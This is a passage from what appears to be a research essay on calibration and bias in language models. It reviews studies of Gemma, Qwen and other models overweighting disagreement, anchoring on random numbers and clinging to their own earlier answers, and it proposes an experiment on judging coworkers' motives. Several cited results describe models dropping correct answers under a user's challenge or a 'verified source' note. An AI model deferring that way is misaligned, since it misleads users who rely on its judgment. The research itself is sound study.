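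In the bottom right cell, Gemma gave the adviser's disagreement too much weight but also stuck too closely to its own answer. These two large errors nearly cancelled out, leaving it close to the Bayesian observer. Ordinary conversations resemble this condition because the model's answer is normally in view. A researcher who tested only such conversations might conclude that Gemma responds to criticism about as it should.

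### Too much weight on disagreement

Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident that the answer is b, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy says it is a. A Bayesian observer would multiply the initial 4 to 1 odds on b by 0.3/0.7, which leaves about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.63, and so would stay with b.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, and Gemma would switch its answer to a. Agreement moved its confidence only 1.10 times as far as the rule requires. When Gemma could see its first answer, the figure for disagreement was 2.0, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

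The points at which Gemma switched answers show the problem more directly. A Bayesian observer switches when the adviser is more likely to be right than she is, so her confidence threshold for switching equals the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Bayesian observer switches below | Gemma usually switches below | Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio implied by Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
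| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 24 |

*Confidence in the first answer at which each observer gives way to a disagreeing adviser, with Gemma's first answer hidden. The last column is the odds at Gemma's threshold.*

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. Gemma still usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its confidence in that answer was above 0.77. So Gemma reacted to the disagreement itself as well as to how informative it was. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, but they note that simple flattery doesn't explain the results well, because a flattering model should overweight agreement too.

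They also tested whether Gemma stuck to its first answer merely by copying it. In an easy task, identifying which of two numbers was even, they sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own answer 8.8 percent of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question.

A further test separates this bias from anchoring, which should occur no matter who wrote the visible answer. When the prompt attributed that answer to another language model of similar size, the bias vanished. Gemma changed its answer 33 percent of the time with the earlier answer shown and 31 percent with it hidden.

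GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more reluctant to change a visible answer. GPT-4o gave disagreement too much weight as well, but the experimenters couldn't check this for o1-preview because they had no access to its scores. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

### Ownership and criticism in newer models

Later studies differ on how much it matters that the answer is the model's own. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, recorded how Qwen3.5-27B answered exam questions, then put its reasoning and answer back into the prompt before a false claim by "another participant". On questions the model got right only some of the time, this reduced the claim's harm by 22.3 percentage points when the prompt presented the text as the model's own, and by 22.2 points when it presented the text as somebody else's solution.

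These results may not conflict with Gemma's. Ni replayed a full chain of reasoning, which supports an answer no matter who wrote it, while Gemma was shown only a letter. A model might keep any answer that comes with reasoning, but keep a bare letter only when the answer is its own. Ni's closest condition to Gemma's, a bare answer from another participant, was inconclusive because about a fifth of the outputs reached the length limit.

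This protection also makes wrong answers harder to correct. A note giving the correct option, without reasons, fixed 80 percent of Qwen's wrong answers when nothing else preceded it, but only 23 percent when Qwen's own reasoning was in view. Part of this gap appeared even without the note, but after accounting for that, the note's effect was still 40 percentage points smaller when the reasoning was in view.

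*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, also found that the stated author of an answer affected how models rated it. But in a matched test, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, whichever author the prompt named. A model can therefore rate an answer differently depending on who wrote it, yet be no less likely to correct it.

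*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 built on their own earlier answers, the effect on confidence differed between models. The effect was largest for open-ended questions and close to zero for factual ones. Questions about people's motives are usually closer to the open-ended kind.

Models also differ widely in how they respond to challenges. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a single "Are you sure?" often made Claude Haiku 4.5 replace its recommended price with the user's suggestion, even when that was implausible. GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious. Ni cites a comparison in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemma's figure of 2.58 is therefore a poor guide to how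 far other models would move.

### The anchoring index

In the classic anchoring experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25 percent after the low number and 45 percent after the high one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measures such effects on a logarithmic scale:

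anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is ln(45/25) ÷ ln(65/10), or 0.31. That may be high for a random anchor. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect overall but evidence of a smaller effect or none when the anchor was random.

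Jhang asked models factual questions after showing them an anchor, a number 1.5 times too high or too low that the prompt described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did, giving it an anchoring index of about 0.95. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

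The low figures don't prove that newer models resist anchors in general, because a model that can recall the answer doesn't need to rely on the anchor. Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the main anchoring tests because it did too well on the trial questions. A model can't recall the answer to a question about a stranger's motives, so the low figures may not carry over to those judgments.

How much an anchor sways a model seems to depend heavily on the model's confidence. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe earlier work by two of them in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while models with low confidence shifted toward them even when they were right. A Bayesian observer would treat a useful hint this way, since a weak opinion should move further than a firm one. The models' mistake is to treat a random number as a hint.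 If the same holds for judgments of motives, anchors would distort them most when a person's behavior is mixed.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *An Empirical Study of the Anchoring Effect in LLMs* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less of it in reasoning models, during simulated price negotiations. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to think step by step or to ignore the anchor.

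Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different interventions. Training a model to reason at length changes it much more than adding an instruction to a prompt does. In the task of finding a biased button, too, extended reasoning helped far more than asking the model to think step by step.

### Earlier scores and earlier labels

Companies often use language models to grade text, and the prompt may still include an earlier grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which was drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

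Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings. Ratings fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the drop where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried them.

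This is probably not anchoring in the strict sense. A lower anchor should pull a rating further down, but in some of the models, which were examined more closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its value. This was clearest in GPT-4.1. The models may have inferred that a text somebody had sent back was probably weak. Nobody told them the scores were random, so a Bayesian judge would also have lowered the rating somewhat.

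A second experiment is closer to motive attribution because the models chose between categories. In a company's human-labeled data, a wrong earlier label changed 10 percent of the models' correct judgments to match it. An assistant that reads "selfish" in a manager's old note about the colleague might be influenced in the same way.

### Where anchoring occurs in the network

Owusu and colleagues put a sentence about a slot machine before multiple-choice questions. The sentence contained either a number (the anchor) or a row of X's in its place. They traced which connections inside four small models made the anchor's option more competitive with the correct one. These connections began mostly in the middle and late layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, and mostly in earlier layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues had located the anchoring effect in shallow layers.

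Connections between components explained the anchoring effect much better than the components themselves. The best method based on connections scored above 0.91 for every model on a measure of how much of the effect a small part of the network reproduces (the maximum is 1), while no method based on components scored above 0.72. Within each model, high and low anchors worked through nearly the same layers. Further training to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, but the layers involved stayed largely the same. An experimenter who located the effect in one model would therefore have to search for it again in another.

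### Predictions for motives

These experiments used latitudes, exam questions, prices and the quality of texts. Their results suggest predictions about motives but do not confirm any of them.

If a model anchors, early choices will affect its judgment more than later ones. Suppose the prompt says that half the team is selfish, and the colleague takes the easy shift on two weekends and shares fairly on two others. With the likelihoods used before, each easy shift multiplies the odds on "selfish" by 2.67 and each fair one by 0.29. A Bayesian observer would end with a 0.37 probability that the colleague is selfish, whatever the order. A model that counted the first weekend twice would end at 0.61 if that weekend was an easy shift and 0.14 if it was a fair one.

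Some results cast doubt on the direction of this prediction. In Ni's experiment, a false claim with no supporting argument did the most harm just before the model answered, causing errors on 22 percent of questions, compared with 11 percent when it came at the start. With a persuasive argument attached, the claim did more harm before the question than after it (67 against 40 percent). Models that counted letters without reasoning also gave the latest letters too much weight. Perhaps an early sentence that explains the colleague's character affects how a model interprets later weekends, while a single early choice loses its influence.

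*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of order, though for a diagnosis rather than a motive. Language models played doctors discussing a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms, with the specialists in six different orders. The pediatrician model's view of whether an infection was the cause changed with the order, and rheumatologists influenced it most when they came early. Notes written early in the medical record also kept their influence after later evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes weakened that influence.

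Each specialist could request tests and write notes for the next one to read, so changing the order of the specialists also changed the evidence. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of order. The averages also came from only three runs.

Choice-supportive bias predicts that a model will keep favoring a motive it has already named. An observer who started at 9 to 1 in favor of "generous" still thinks the colleague is probably generous after two easy shifts, so a model might reasonably give that answer then. After three more, the probability of "selfish" should be 0.94. If the bias holds, a model with its earlier answer in context will give a lower probability than one answering for the first time. Asking after every weekend in a single conversation could therefore create the conservatism the experimenter is trying to measure.

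Because models overweight disagreement, a user's objection is likely to move them too far. After one easy shift, the observer's confidence in "generous" is 0.77. At that level of confidence, Gemma, with its first answer hidden, changed its answer half the time when an adviser no better than chance disagreed. A model that treated motives as Gemma treated latitudes would drop "generous" about half the time when someone who knew nothing about the colleague disagreed. It would probably do so less often if it could see its own answer. A real user may know the colleague well, in which case the objection is good evidence.

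### An experiment to tell the effects apart

The experimenter could invent coworkers and state in the prompt how many are selfish, how often each type takes the easy shift, and that the weekends appear in random order. These details would determine the correct answer. Each version of the prompt would change one thing.

| Change to the prompt | Trained prior | Anchoring | Defending an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
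| Call the types "blue" and "green" instead of "generous" and "selfish" | Error shrinks | No change | No change |
| Reverse the weekends and ask only at the end | No change | Answer changes | No change |
| Change an irrelevant number in the story | No change | Answer changes | No change |
| Replace the model's earlier answer with "xx" | No change | Pull of that answer disappears | Pull of that answer disappears |
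| Attribute that answer to another model | No change | Pull remains | Pull disappears |

*Predicted results if only one of the effects is present.*

The last change works only if the earlier answer is a single word with no reasoning, since Ni's results suggest that models tend to keep an answer that comes with reasoning, whoever wrote it. The prompt should also say that the other model saw the same weekends, so that its opinion adds little evidence. To test the response to criticism, the experimenter could end some prompts with an objection from a person who is right about such coworkers half the time, so that any change in the answer would be an error.

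The remaining difficulty is measuring confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael et al., 2026) found that current models are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people adjusted their estimates of their performance after finishing a task, while four language models did not. A model whose real confidence in "generous" is 0.80 but whose raw probability is 0.99 will appear to have started with an immovable prior. Correcting this requires an answer key, which does not exist for real people's motives. An experimenter can create one by inventing coworkers, but would have to work out the correction again for each model, since the divisor of 3.3 applies only to Gemma 3 12B answering questions about latitude.
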